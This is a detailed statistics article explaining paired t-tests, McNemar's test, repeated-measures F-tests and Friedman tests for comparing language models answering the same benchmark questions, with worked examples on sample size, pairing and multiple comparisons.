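# Paired t-tests, F-tests and distribution-free bounds for comparing models on the same questions

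## The problem: two models, one set of questions

An evaluation of a language model uses a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, most often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's score is the average over all questions. Developers use these scores to choose between two models, two versions of one model, or two prompts (the written instructions sent with each question), and they usually give both candidates the same questions. One candidate nearly always scores higher. Statisticians have had methods since at least the 1940s for judging whether such a lead would persist on other questions, but people who report evaluations often don't use them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which authors print the top score in bold and do not necessarily test it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) still calls the bare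 comparison of two accuracies the dominant practice.

In a hypothetical comparison, models A and B answer the same 300 items, where an item is one evaluation question that every model in the comparison answers. A gets 210 right (70%) and B gets 192 right (64%).

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 174 | 36 | 210 |
| **A wrong** | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| **Total** | 192 | 108 | 300 |

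The totals give the two scores, and the four inner cells show where the gap comes from. The paired difference on each item is A's score minus B's. It is 0 on the 246 items where both models are right or both are wrong, +1 on the 36 items that only A gets right, and −1 on the 18 that only B gets right. The average is (36 − 18)/300 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The whole gap therefore comes from the 54 discordant items, those that only one model gets right.

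### What the gap estimates

A did better than B on these 300 items, and no statistics are needed to establish that. The uncertainty concerns items that neither model has seen. Miller therefore supposes that the items in an evaluation are a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, one that is hypothetical and infinite. The quantity of interest is the mean paired difference over that population:

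δ = E[A(x) − B(x)]

Here x is an item drawn at random, A(x) and B(x) are the two models' scores on it, and E is the average over all possible draws. The observed 0.06 is an estimate of δ.

For many benchmarks, the random draw is a convenient assumption that isn't true, since their creators wrote or collected the questions and had no master list to sample from. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even "non-parametric" methods, which make no assumption about the shape of the data, still assume random sampling or randomization. That assumption is hard to satisfy, and a test on badly chosen questions can give a precise answer about the wrong population.

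If only the items at hand matter, and not the population they come from, the gap is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test, as Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Wang (2025) gives two examples of this case in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*: a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public, and an attempt on specific open problems such as P versus NP. Wang adds a qualification that Kotawala's remark omits: language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run on the same items can give different answers and a different gap.

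Chance affects the scores in two ways, which Wang calls prediction noise (the variation from one set of answers to the next) and data noise (the variation from one set of questions to the next). To isolate data noise, Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions and two models that never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that the first model answers correctly, its score varies between draws with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a difference of two is ordinary. Repeated runs on the same questions would not show this variation, because every run would return 50 and 52. In the running example, a second draw of 300 items might include 30 that only A gets right and 24 that only B gets right, which would make the gap 2 points.

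### The vocabulary of a test

The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over repeated draws of items. For a share s of correct answers on n independent items, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 2.6 points for A's score and 2.8 for B's.

A 95% confidence interval for a score runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 64.8% to 75.2% for A and 58.6% to 69.4% for B. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way over many draws of items would contain the population value. The 95% describes the procedure, because any single interval either contains the value or does not. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with tests alone, but many respondents still overstate the certainty that an interval contains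 the true value.

The intervals for A and B overlap, but that doesn't show that the gap is noise. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the 95% interval for the difference between the estimates excludes zero. Separate intervals also don't account for both models answering the same questions. Testing the gap therefore requires a standard error for the gap itself.

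The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested. Here it is that δ = 0, meaning that the two models have the same average score over the whole population of items. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. For A and B, this is the probability of a gap of 6 points or more in either direction if δ were zero and every other assumption held. The p-value is not the probability that δ is zero, and it does not measure the size of the gap, since even a tiny difference produces a small p-value with enough items.

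The false-positive rate, written alpha, is the chance that a test declares a difference when there is none. The analyst fixes alpha before seeing the data, usually at 0.05, and calls the result significant if the p-value is at most alpha. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. But Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a difference is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good, especially on a small set of questions.

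A test is conservative when its true false-positive rate is lower than its stated one. For example, a test with a stated alpha of 0.05 might have a true false-positive rate of 0.01. Such a test has less power, so it misses some real differences that a better-calibrated test would detect. Intervals are also called conservative when they are wider than they need to be.

### Three uses of the same comparison

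How much protection against error a test needs depends on what happens after it. Suppose first that a developer wants to publish the claim that A beats B. The developer runs one test, at the end, on one pair of models and one set of items, and readers need the test's actual false-positive rate to match the stated alpha. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports such a test. On 268 shared questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference the paper reports as not significant (p = 0.243). Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, had a p-value below 0.001.

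In close cases, the verdict can depend on the choice of test. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. An approximate test gives p = 0.049, and its exact version gives p = 0.054. Anyone who runs both and reports the approximate result has not kept to an alpha of 0.05.

A leaderboard of K models implies a claim about each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four models make six pairs and nine make 36. Each pair is another chance of a false positive. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 questions, 2,000 times, and tested all six pairs at alpha 0.05. At least one pair was falsely significant in 19% of the runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests, reduced this to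 4%. A leaderboard therefore needs a limit on the chance of any false claim in the whole table.

The correction also changes which differences between real models count as significant. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published table of nine models on the older MMLU benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired analysis might well have found more of the gaps significant.

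Kotawala applied a stricter standard and asked whether each benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power at alpha 0.05. That requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for significance. On one public leaderboard 11 of 40 pairs fell short of this standard, as did 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten. Falling short does not show that two models are equal, and a pair can fall short even when its gap is significant, as the HellaSwag pair does. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) complain in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that a table of bare averages presents gaps within the noise as definitive rankings, and these counts support that complaint. Operators of public leaderboards also keep adding results, and readers look whenever they like. An interval computed for a single look at a fixed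 number of items does not account for this.

The third use is a search. A developer has dozens of candidate prompts and wants to find a good one without paying to run them all on every item, so the developer checks the scores after each batch and discards the candidates that look weak. Nobody publishes these intermediate results, and a false positive between two equally good prompts does little harm, since dropping either one loses nothing. The harmful mistake is to drop the best prompt because the first few batches happened to favour worse ones. Low power also costs money, because weak candidates that survive need further evaluations. The developer can therefore reasonably accept a higher alpha than would be defensible in a published claim, but needs to limit the chance of losing the best candidate at any point in the search, which involves many comparisons and many looks at the data.

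### The argument for a paired t-test

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) faced this third problem in *CAPO*, a prompt-optimization method that generates new prompts with a language model and drops weak ones batch by batch. CAPO chooses which to drop with a paired t-test, which divides the mean paired difference by its standard error and measures how unusual that ratio would be under the null hypothesis. Alpha is 0.2, four times the customary 0.05. The paper's two-sentence defense of the t-test contains three premises, which the sections below check using the 300 items of models A and B.

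1. **The paired t-test suits commensurable scores better than the F-test does.** Scores are commensurable when a gain of a given size means the same on every item, so that averaging makes sense. The F-test is the common choice in earlier work on dropping candidates early, though the name covers more than one procedure.
2. **The paired t-test is less conservative than Hoeffding's bound.** Hoeffding's bound limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as they stay within a known range.
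3. **The paired t-test is valid if the data are normal or if there are at least 30 observations.** Normal data follow the bell-shaped curve.

Zehle and colleagues use batches of 30 items because the third premise must hold for the test to be valid on the first batch alone. They use at most ten batches, for a maximum of 300 items, the same number as in the table above. They score each answer 1 or 0, so before any adjustment for prompt length, a paired difference can only be −1, 0 or +1. These differences cannot be normally distributed, so the premise depends on the batch size of 30.

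In their setting, the assumption that items are sampled from a population is much closer to the truth than it is for a typical benchmark. They drew their 300 items at random from training sets of between about 1,000 and 120,000 examples, and their stated goal is to find the prompt with the highest expected score over the distribution behind those examples.

All three premises concern a single test on a single sample, but CAPO compares many pairs of prompts and can repeat the comparisons after every batch. Zehle and colleagues deliberately do not correct for multiple tests, because a correction would make the test more conservative and so eliminate fewer prompts early. Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish how often such a procedure discards a prompt it should have kept.

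## Why pairing matters: the paired t-test and McNemar's test

Some questions are harder than others for every model. If a draw of 300 items contains many hard ones, both A and B score lower than usual, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared drop. An unpaired comparison loses this benefit because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items, either of which might have been harder. The gap between A and B is significant at alpha 0.05 only in the paired analysis.

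### The variance of a difference

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. If μA and μB are the two models' mean scores over the whole population of items, the paired difference on an item departs from its own mean by (A − μA) − (B − μB). Squaring this and averaging over items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

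The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of the product (A − μA)(B − μB). It is positive when A and B tend to get the same items right. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. If the two models have equal variances, the formula simplifies to 2Var(A)(1 − ρ), so pairing reduces the variance by a fraction ρ compared with an unpaired analysis.

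If a model gets a share s of the items right, its right-or-wrong scores have variance s(1 − s), which is 0.21 for A and 0.2304 for B. Both models are right on 174 of the 300 items, a share of 0.58. If their successes were unrelated, that share would be about 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.448. The covariance is the difference, 0.58 − 0.448 = 0.132, and the correlation is 0.132/√(0.21 × 0.2304) = 0.60.

An unpaired analysis omits the covariance. Its variance is 0.21 + 0.2304 = 0.4404 per item, and its standard error is √(0.4404/300), or 3.8 points. The paired variance is 0.4404 − 0.264 = 0.1764, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points.

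The paired t-test gets the same result directly from the differences, without computing a correlation:

t = D̄ / (s_D/√n)

Here D̄ is the mean paired difference and s_D is the standard deviation of the differences, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. The analyst compares t with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution because s_D is an estimate. With 299 degrees of freedom, the two distributions are almost the same.

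| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance per item** | 0.440 | 0.176 |
| **Standard error** | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| **Gap in standard errors** | z = 1.57 | t = 2.47 |
| **p-value** | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| **95% interval for the gap** | −1.5 to 13.5 points | 1.2 to 10.8 points |

The gap is 6 points in both columns, but it is significant at the 5% level only in the paired analysis. A developer who used separate sets of items would need about 750 items for each model to match the paired precision.

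### McNemar's test

In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test that uses only the discordant items. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good over the population, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In 54 tosses one expects 27 heads with a standard deviation of √54/2 = 3.7, so A's 36 wins lie 2.45 standard deviations above expectation. McNemar's statistic is the square of that number:

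Q = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 18²/54 = 6.0

McNemar's test compares its statistic with the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The p-value in this example is 0.014. An exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal approximation.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) explain in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the test conditions on the number of discordant pairs, so the 246 items on which A and B agree drop out of the calculation. They also point out that the statistic is the same whether all pairs are assumed to share one set of probabilities or each pair has its own. This suits benchmarks, whose items vary a great deal in difficulty. The agreed items still affect the size of the gap. With 36 wins against 18, Q is 6.0 whether the models answered 300 items or 3,000, but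 the gap shrinks from 6 points to 0.6 with the larger set.

McNemar's test and the paired t-test look different and are nearly the same test. Each discordant item contributes exactly 1 to the sum of squared differences and every other item contributes 0, so that sum is b + c. The sample variance is therefore

s_D² = [(b + c) − (b − c)²/n]/(n − 1)

Putting this and D̄ = (b − c)/n into the formula for t, squaring, and dividing top and bottom by b + c gives

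t² = (n − 1)Q/(n − Q)

For A and B, t² = 299 × 6/294 = 6.10, so t = 2.47, as in the table. Since t² rises whenever Q rises, the two tests always rank results by strength in the same order and can differ only in their thresholds. At 300 items the thresholds are nearly identical, since McNemar's 5% threshold of Q = 3.84 corresponds to t = 1.969 and the t-test's is 1.968.

The two statistics differ slightly because they use different variances. McNemar's test uses the variance that would hold if δ were zero, which is the discordant share, 54/300 = 0.18. The t-test subtracts the squared gap from that share and uses 0.1764. Wang does the same algebra for the bootstrap, which redraws the items many times with replacement, and concludes that it also gives the same answer when the gap is small compared with the discordant share. For a large set of right-or-wrong items, then, the choice among the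 three matters little. CAPO's paired t-test amounts to McNemar's test, at least before the adjustment for prompt length. The t-test also handles partial credit and averages of several answers, for which McNemar's test is not defined.

### What pairing cannot remove

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, has strongly influenced current practice. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain inspect_evals, an open collection of more than 70 evaluations, adopted Miller's paired and unpaired analyses, and Wang estimates variances the same way. Miller uses a separate term for the randomness in a model's answers.

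In this framework, a model's score on question i is

s_i = x_i + ε_i

The conditional mean x_i is the score the model would average over endless attempts at that question. The remainder ε_i averages zero, and its variance σ_i² reflects the luck of a single attempt. Over a random draw of questions the two parts add up:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²]

Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise. The luck in A's answer is independent of the luck in B's, so the covariance between the scores comes entirely from the conditional means. Pairing can therefore remove only the variance that comes from shared difficulty, and the prediction noise of both models stays in the paired difference in full.

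That can leave little variance for pairing to remove. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average prediction variance is 1/6, twice as large, for a total of 1/4. Suppose two such models have conditional means with a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 1/24, so the correlation between their right-or-wrong scores is only (1/24)/(1/4) = 1/6, and pairing removes a sixth of the variance. Even if the conditional means were perfectly correlated, the correlation between the scores would be only 1/3.

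Averaging the scores of K answers to each question reduces the prediction variance from σ_i² to σ_i²/K. In the same example, two answers cut the total variance of one model's score by a third, and four answers cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance of the conditional means remains. Miller advises raising K until the prediction variance is small compared with Var(x). Abbas and colleagues estimate both variances from ten runs on 100 randomly chosen questions. If the answer is a single token (the unit of text that a model produces at each step), one can remove prediction noise altogether by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct token as its score, instead of sampling answers.

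Miller advises against doing this by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, even though that would take less computation. At a temperature of zero, a model always gets a true-or-false question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it was previously right 40% of the time. In the example above, this raises the variance of the conditional means from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature, so the analyst gains nothing, and averaging several answers to each question can no longer help.

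Wang measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, Var(A − B) is close to p(1 − p) on many benchmarks, where p is the accuracy of one of the models. An unpaired analysis of two similar models would use 2p(1 − p), so pairing roughly halves the variance, which implies a correlation near 0.5. This is higher than the ceiling of 1/3 in Miller's example because difficulty is not spread evenly. In Wang's data, a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so luck has less effect on each answer. A and B have a correlation of 0.60, slightly higher than the rule implies.

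Once pairing has removed the shared difficulty, most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise, so pairing works best when combined with averaging answers. For two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at 5%. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On 500 software-repair tasks, Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model. The gap was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, and 3.5 when the paired analysis also averaged over five consecutive saved versions of each model.

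Averaging over repeated answers changes what the test measures. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right each time it answers and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the difference becomes significant. But either model could reach 100% by answering each question many times and taking a majority vote, so anyone who plans to use the models that way has no reason to prefer B.

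### Planning the number of questions

Miller's framework also gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of size δ with a chosen alpha and power:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' conditional means, σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. For an alpha of 0.05 and power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum, 2.80, is the number of standard errors that Kotawala requires, and its square is 7.85.

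Miller's worked example contains an arithmetic error. The example compares two models with no prediction noise, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired variance of their difference is 1/6. The covariance is 1/24, as Miller states, and subtracting twice that leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. Miller reports a reduction of one third, to 1/9, which would be correct if the correlation were 1/3.

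Miller then puts the wrong value into the sample-size formula and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² = 969 questions. The correct figure is 727. A second example, with 198 questions and the prediction noise added back, also uses 1/9. Miller finds that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the correct 1/12, the gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The general formulas are correct. A table of invented results elsewhere in the paper is also correct: a correlation of 0.50 reduces a standard error of about 1.0 point to 0.7, as halving the variance should. Miller appears not to have issued a correction.

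The slip matters less than the assumption of no prediction noise. Miller concludes from the 969 figure that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. If the same two models gave one right-or-wrong answer per question, the paired variance would be 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/12, and detecting a 3-point gap would take 3,634 questions. With the variance of A and B, 0.1764, it would take 1,539. A thousand questions is therefore too few for a typical single-answer comparison at that gap, even though the slip made Miller's estimate too high.

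### How many published gaps are large enough

The standard that Kotawala applied to public leaderboards comes from the same formula, with the observed gap as δ and the total paired variance of the scores:

N* = 7.85 × Var(A − B)/δ²

A pair meets the standard if q = N/N* is at least 1, where N is the number of items in the benchmark. For A and B, N* is 385, so q is 300/385 = 0.78. Their gap is significant (p = 0.014), but the benchmark would have needed 85 more items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gap.

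For a single pair, q is the squared test statistic divided by 7.85, so it contains no information that the p-value lacks, as Kotawala acknowledges. Requiring q to be at least 1 is the same as requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less, so the pairs counted as falling short are those with larger p-values. These counts are also uncertain because they depend on the observed gaps, which have large uncertainty for close pairs. Kotawala resampled the items for the seven closest pairs on one leaderboard, and for three of those pairs the plausible values of N* included values below the size of the benchmark.

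That leaderboard, the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, supplied results for five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Pairing the models on each benchmark gives 40 pairs. The 11 that fall short are all 7 pairs within 2 points of each other and 4 of the 10 pairs between 2 and 5 points apart. None of the 23 pairs with larger gaps falls short. To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, resampled N* items 1,000 times for each pair, and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples, and in 69% to 72% when each sample had a fifth fewer items.

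Across the 40 pairs, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. These ratios are close to the theoretical value of 1/(1 − ρ). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, so the saving is over a method that ignores the pairing, not over the one Miller recommends.

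The effect of correlation is easiest to see among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. The second- and third-ranked models are 1.73 points apart with a correlation of 0.93, and 778 items would be enough to detect that gap. The fifth and sixth are slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but their correlation is only 0.45, so detecting the gap would take 5,787 items. Four neighbouring pairs would require more items than MMLU-Pro has. One of them has a p-value of 0.008 and would require 13,086 items, while the closest pair, 0.08 points apart, would require about 2.7 million.

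Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives only half the number of items needed. The shortcut multiplies 7.85/h² by 1 − ρ to account for pairing, where h is Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions, and ρ is the correlation. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 736 × 0.7 = 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028. The shortcut includes the variance of only one model, although both models contribute to the variance of the difference A − B.

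According to Kotawala, Jacob Cohen's textbook formula and two common calculators, G*Power and the R package pwr, all return 736. That is the number of items needed to test one model's score against a fixed target. An unpaired comparison of 65% with 60% needs about 1,470 items per model, so a calculator should be checked with these inputs before anyone relies on it. If it returns about 1,470, as the Python library statsmodels does in Kotawala's comparison, multiplying by 1 − ρ is safe. Kotawala does not claim to know whether the error occurs in published evaluations.

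### When pairing gains little

For right-or-wrong scores and a small gap, the paired variance is close to the share of discordant items, d. The smallest gap that n items can detect with 80% power at alpha 0.05 is then about 2.80√(d/n), so the less often two systems disagree, the smaller the gap that can be detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, applies this to its own results. A 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the model's input is more informative than a 3.5-point gain from selecting different video frames, because the versions with and without the added evidence disagree on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items.

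A very small benchmark has little power to separate systems, even when they rarely disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and its five best systems disagree on 3.6% of them on average. At a stricter alpha of 0.01, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8. The gap between two systems cannot exceed the share of items on which they disagree, so a system would have to win essentially all of those items for the gap to be detectable.

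Pairing helps least when the two sets of scores are nearly unrelated. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares the accuracy of image classifiers before and after changes to the same images. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance is about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduces the standard error by about 40%. The ratio of paired to unpaired variance is 0.55 and 0.87 on two other sources of images. It approaches 1 for the most extreme recaptured images, because the results on the altered images hardly vary and so can covary only slightly with the results on the originals. Similarly, Wang reports that when models score near random guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the noise is closer to what independent answers would produce.

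None of this is a reason to prefer the unpaired test. If the correlation is zero, the two standard errors are equal, and if it is negative, the paired one is larger because the unpaired one understates the uncertainty.

### When only the averages are public

A paired test needs the result on each item, but many published comparisons give only the totals. If a comparison reported only that A got 210 of 300 items right and B got 192, the number that both got right could be anything from 102 to 192. The number of discordant items could then be anything from 198 down to 18, Q could range from 1.6 to 18, and the p-value could range from 0.20 down to 0.00002.

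Wang's rule of thumb offers a rough substitute. Applied to A's accuracy, it gives a standard error of √(0.21/300) = 2.6 points and a p-value of about 0.02, close to the correct 0.014. The rule can also suggest what an unpaired analysis misses. Chandrahas found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o on 14,042 MMLU questions was not significant after correction. Unpaired, that gap is 2.2 standard errors, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.03. If the correlation between the two models' scores were 0.5, the gap would be 3.1 standard errors, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.002. Confirming this would require the models' answers to the individual questions.

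For two models, one extra number is enough. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the scores, from which a reader can compute the paired standard error:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With standard errors of 2.6 and 2.8 points and a correlation of 0.60, this gives the 2.4 points found above. A leaderboard needs a separate correlation for each pair of models. Wang explains that a single error bar per model cannot replace these correlations because the uncertainty of a gap depends on the pair. Two similar models, for example, may differ greatly from a third and hardly at all from each other. Publishing every model's result on every item lets readers test any pair.

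## What "F-test" means, and when ranks or averages should decide

CAPO's first premise is that a paired t-test suits its scores better than "the commonly used F-test". Several procedures share that name. In introductory textbooks, the name usually refers to a test of whether two variances are equal, based on dividing one by the other. That test is useless for choosing a model, since right-or-wrong scores have the same variance at 30% accuracy as at 70%.

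The repeated-measures F-test compares the average scores of several models on the same items. The Friedman test ranks the models within each item and compares their rank sums. The 5×2 cross-validation F-test compares two learning algorithms by retraining them on different halves of the data.

Zehle and colleagues use "F-test" to mean the Friedman test. They take the premise from a paper on irace, a software package that tunes an algorithm's settings by evaluating many candidates and dropping the weak ones. "F-test" is the label for the Friedman test in irace's options, and it goes back to F-Race, a method that Birattari, Stützle and colleagues introduced in 2002 in *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics*. A reader who takes "F-test" to mean analysis of variance will misread the premise, because the repeated-measures F-test compares averages and needs commensurable scores, just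 as the t-test does.

### The repeated-measures F-test

Analysis of variance splits the total variation in a table of scores into parts. For K models that answer the same n items, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take each model's average, subtract the grand average of all scores, square the result, add up over models and multiply by n. This is the variation between models.
2. Do the same with each item's average over the models, and multiply by K. This is the variation in item difficulty.
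3. Subtract both from the total squared variation of the scores around the grand average. The remainder is the residual.
4. Divide the variation between models by K − 1 and the residual by (n − 1)(K − 1). The ratio of these two mean squares is F.

If all models have the same population average, F should be near 1. The analyst compares F to the F distribution with K − 1 and (n − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. For models A and B, the grand average is 0.67, and the parts are as follows.

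| | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **Items** | 105.66 | 299 | 0.353 |
| **Residual** | 26.46 | 299 | 0.0885 |
| **Total** | 132.66 | 599 | |

F is 0.54/0.0885 = 6.10, with a p-value of 0.014. This is the square of the paired t of 2.47, and the two p-values are identical. As Mandujano Reyes notes, F = t² holds for any two models on any scores, so the paired t-test and the repeated-measures F-test are equivalent when comparing two models.

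Differences between items make up 80% of the total variation here. Without the second step, all of that variation would stay in the residual, and F would fall to 2.44 with a p-value of 0.12, which leads to the same conclusion as the unpaired test. The second step removes the item variation, as pairing does, but works for any number of models.

### The Friedman test

The Friedman test discards the scores and keeps only their order within each item. The best model on an item gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy. If R_j is the sum of model j's ranks over all items and r_ij is its rank on item i, the statistic is

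T = (K − 1) Σ_j (R_j − n(K + 1)/2)² / (Σ_i Σ_j r_ij² − nK(K + 1)²/4)

The numerator measures how far the rank sums lie from the value they would share if no model were better than another. The denominator measures how much the ranks vary within items. For large n, the analyst compares T to a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

A and B tie on 246 items, where each gets rank 1.5. A gets rank 1 on 36 items and rank 2 on 18, so its rank sum is 369 + 36 + 36 = 441, and B's is 459. Each differs from the expected 450 by 9, so the numerator is 81 + 81 = 162. The squared ranks sum to 1,377, and subtracting 1,350 leaves a denominator of 27. T is therefore 162/27 = 6.0, which equals McNemar's statistic for the same data.

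Many textbooks print a simpler formula, 12/(nK(K + 1)) times the sum of squared deviations, which assumes no ties. On A and B it gives a statistic of 1.08 and a p-value of 0.30. Right-or-wrong scores produce ties on most items, so anyone who codes the test from this formula will miss most real differences. The code behind irace, *Racing methods for the selection of the best* (Birattari, 2003), includes the correction for ties.

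The F-test and the Friedman test also have different null hypotheses. The null hypothesis of the repeated-measures F-test is that all models have the same average. Birattari and colleagues state the Friedman null as every ordering of the candidates within an item being equally likely. Two models with equal averages can still violate the Friedman null if one wins often by small margins and loses rarely but by large ones.

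### Right-or-wrong scores make the tests equivalent

When every score is 1 or 0, the ranks contain the same information as the scores. Suppose r of K models get an item right. They share ranks 1 to r, which average (r + 1)/2, and the others share ranks r + 1 to K, which average (r + 1 + K)/2. The gap between a right answer and a wrong one is K/2 for any r. Ranking therefore only rescales the scores and shifts all scores on an item by the same amount, so the model with the highest accuracy always has the best rank sum.

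The Friedman statistic for such scores is known as Cochran's Q, and for two models it reduces to McNemar's Q. It also determines the repeated-measures F exactly:

F = (n − 1)T/(n(K − 1) − T)

With K = 2, this is the formula that linked t² to McNemar's Q in the previous section. For more models, it shows that a Friedman test can't corroborate an F-test on right-or-wrong scores, because F can be calculated from the Friedman statistic. Mandujano Reyes gives the common advice to treat the F-test as an approximation on such scores and corroborate it with a Friedman test, and reports that the two agreed closely on six models and 1,497 items, with F = 4.45 and a Friedman statistic of 22.2 (both p = 0.00048). Putting 22.2 into the formula gives 1,496 × 22.2/(7,485 − 22.2) = 4.45, so the tests had to agree. Mandujano Reyes also suggests checking with a logistic mixed model, which uses different assumptions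 and could have given a different answer.

The equivalence also holds for the pairwise comparisons that F-Race makes after a significant Friedman test. Each comparison divides the difference between two rank sums by a standard error computed from all candidates. On right-or-wrong scores, the result equals a t statistic for the difference in accuracy, with the F-test's residual mean square as its variance. F-Race's comparisons then differ from CAPO's tests only in requiring a significant overall test first and in using one pooled variance instead of a separate estimate for each pair.

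When only two candidates remain, the Birattari code switches from Friedman to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by absolute size and compares the sum of the ranks for items where A leads with the sum for items where B leads. For A and B, all 54 nonzero differences have the same size, so they share a rank and the test again compares 36 wins with 18. The p-value is practically unchanged at 0.014.

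### When ranks and averages disagree

The tests can disagree completely on graded scores, such as partial credit or the share of unit tests a program passes. Suppose two models answer 100 items with graded scores. Model A scores 0.05 higher than Model B on 70 items and 0.30 lower on the other 30. The average paired difference, A minus B, is (70 × 0.05 − 30 × 0.30)/100 = −0.055, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.161.

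| Test | Statistic | p-value | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paired t-test** | t = −3.4 | 0.001 | B |
| **Friedman test** | chi-squared = 16 | 0.00006 | A |
| **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** | rank sums 2,485 and 2,565 | 0.89 | neither |

These results are all valid, because B has the higher average and A wins on most items. The Wilcoxon test uses the order of the sizes but not the sizes themselves, so it falls between the other two. Here, A's many small wins and B's few large ones almost cancel. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because ten times as many items would only make both the t-test and Friedman results more significant. If A's deficits were 0.117 instead of 0.30, the two averages would be equal, and the Friedman statistic would still be 16. That would be a correct rejection of the Friedman null, but a developer who cares about average score would consider it a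 false positive.

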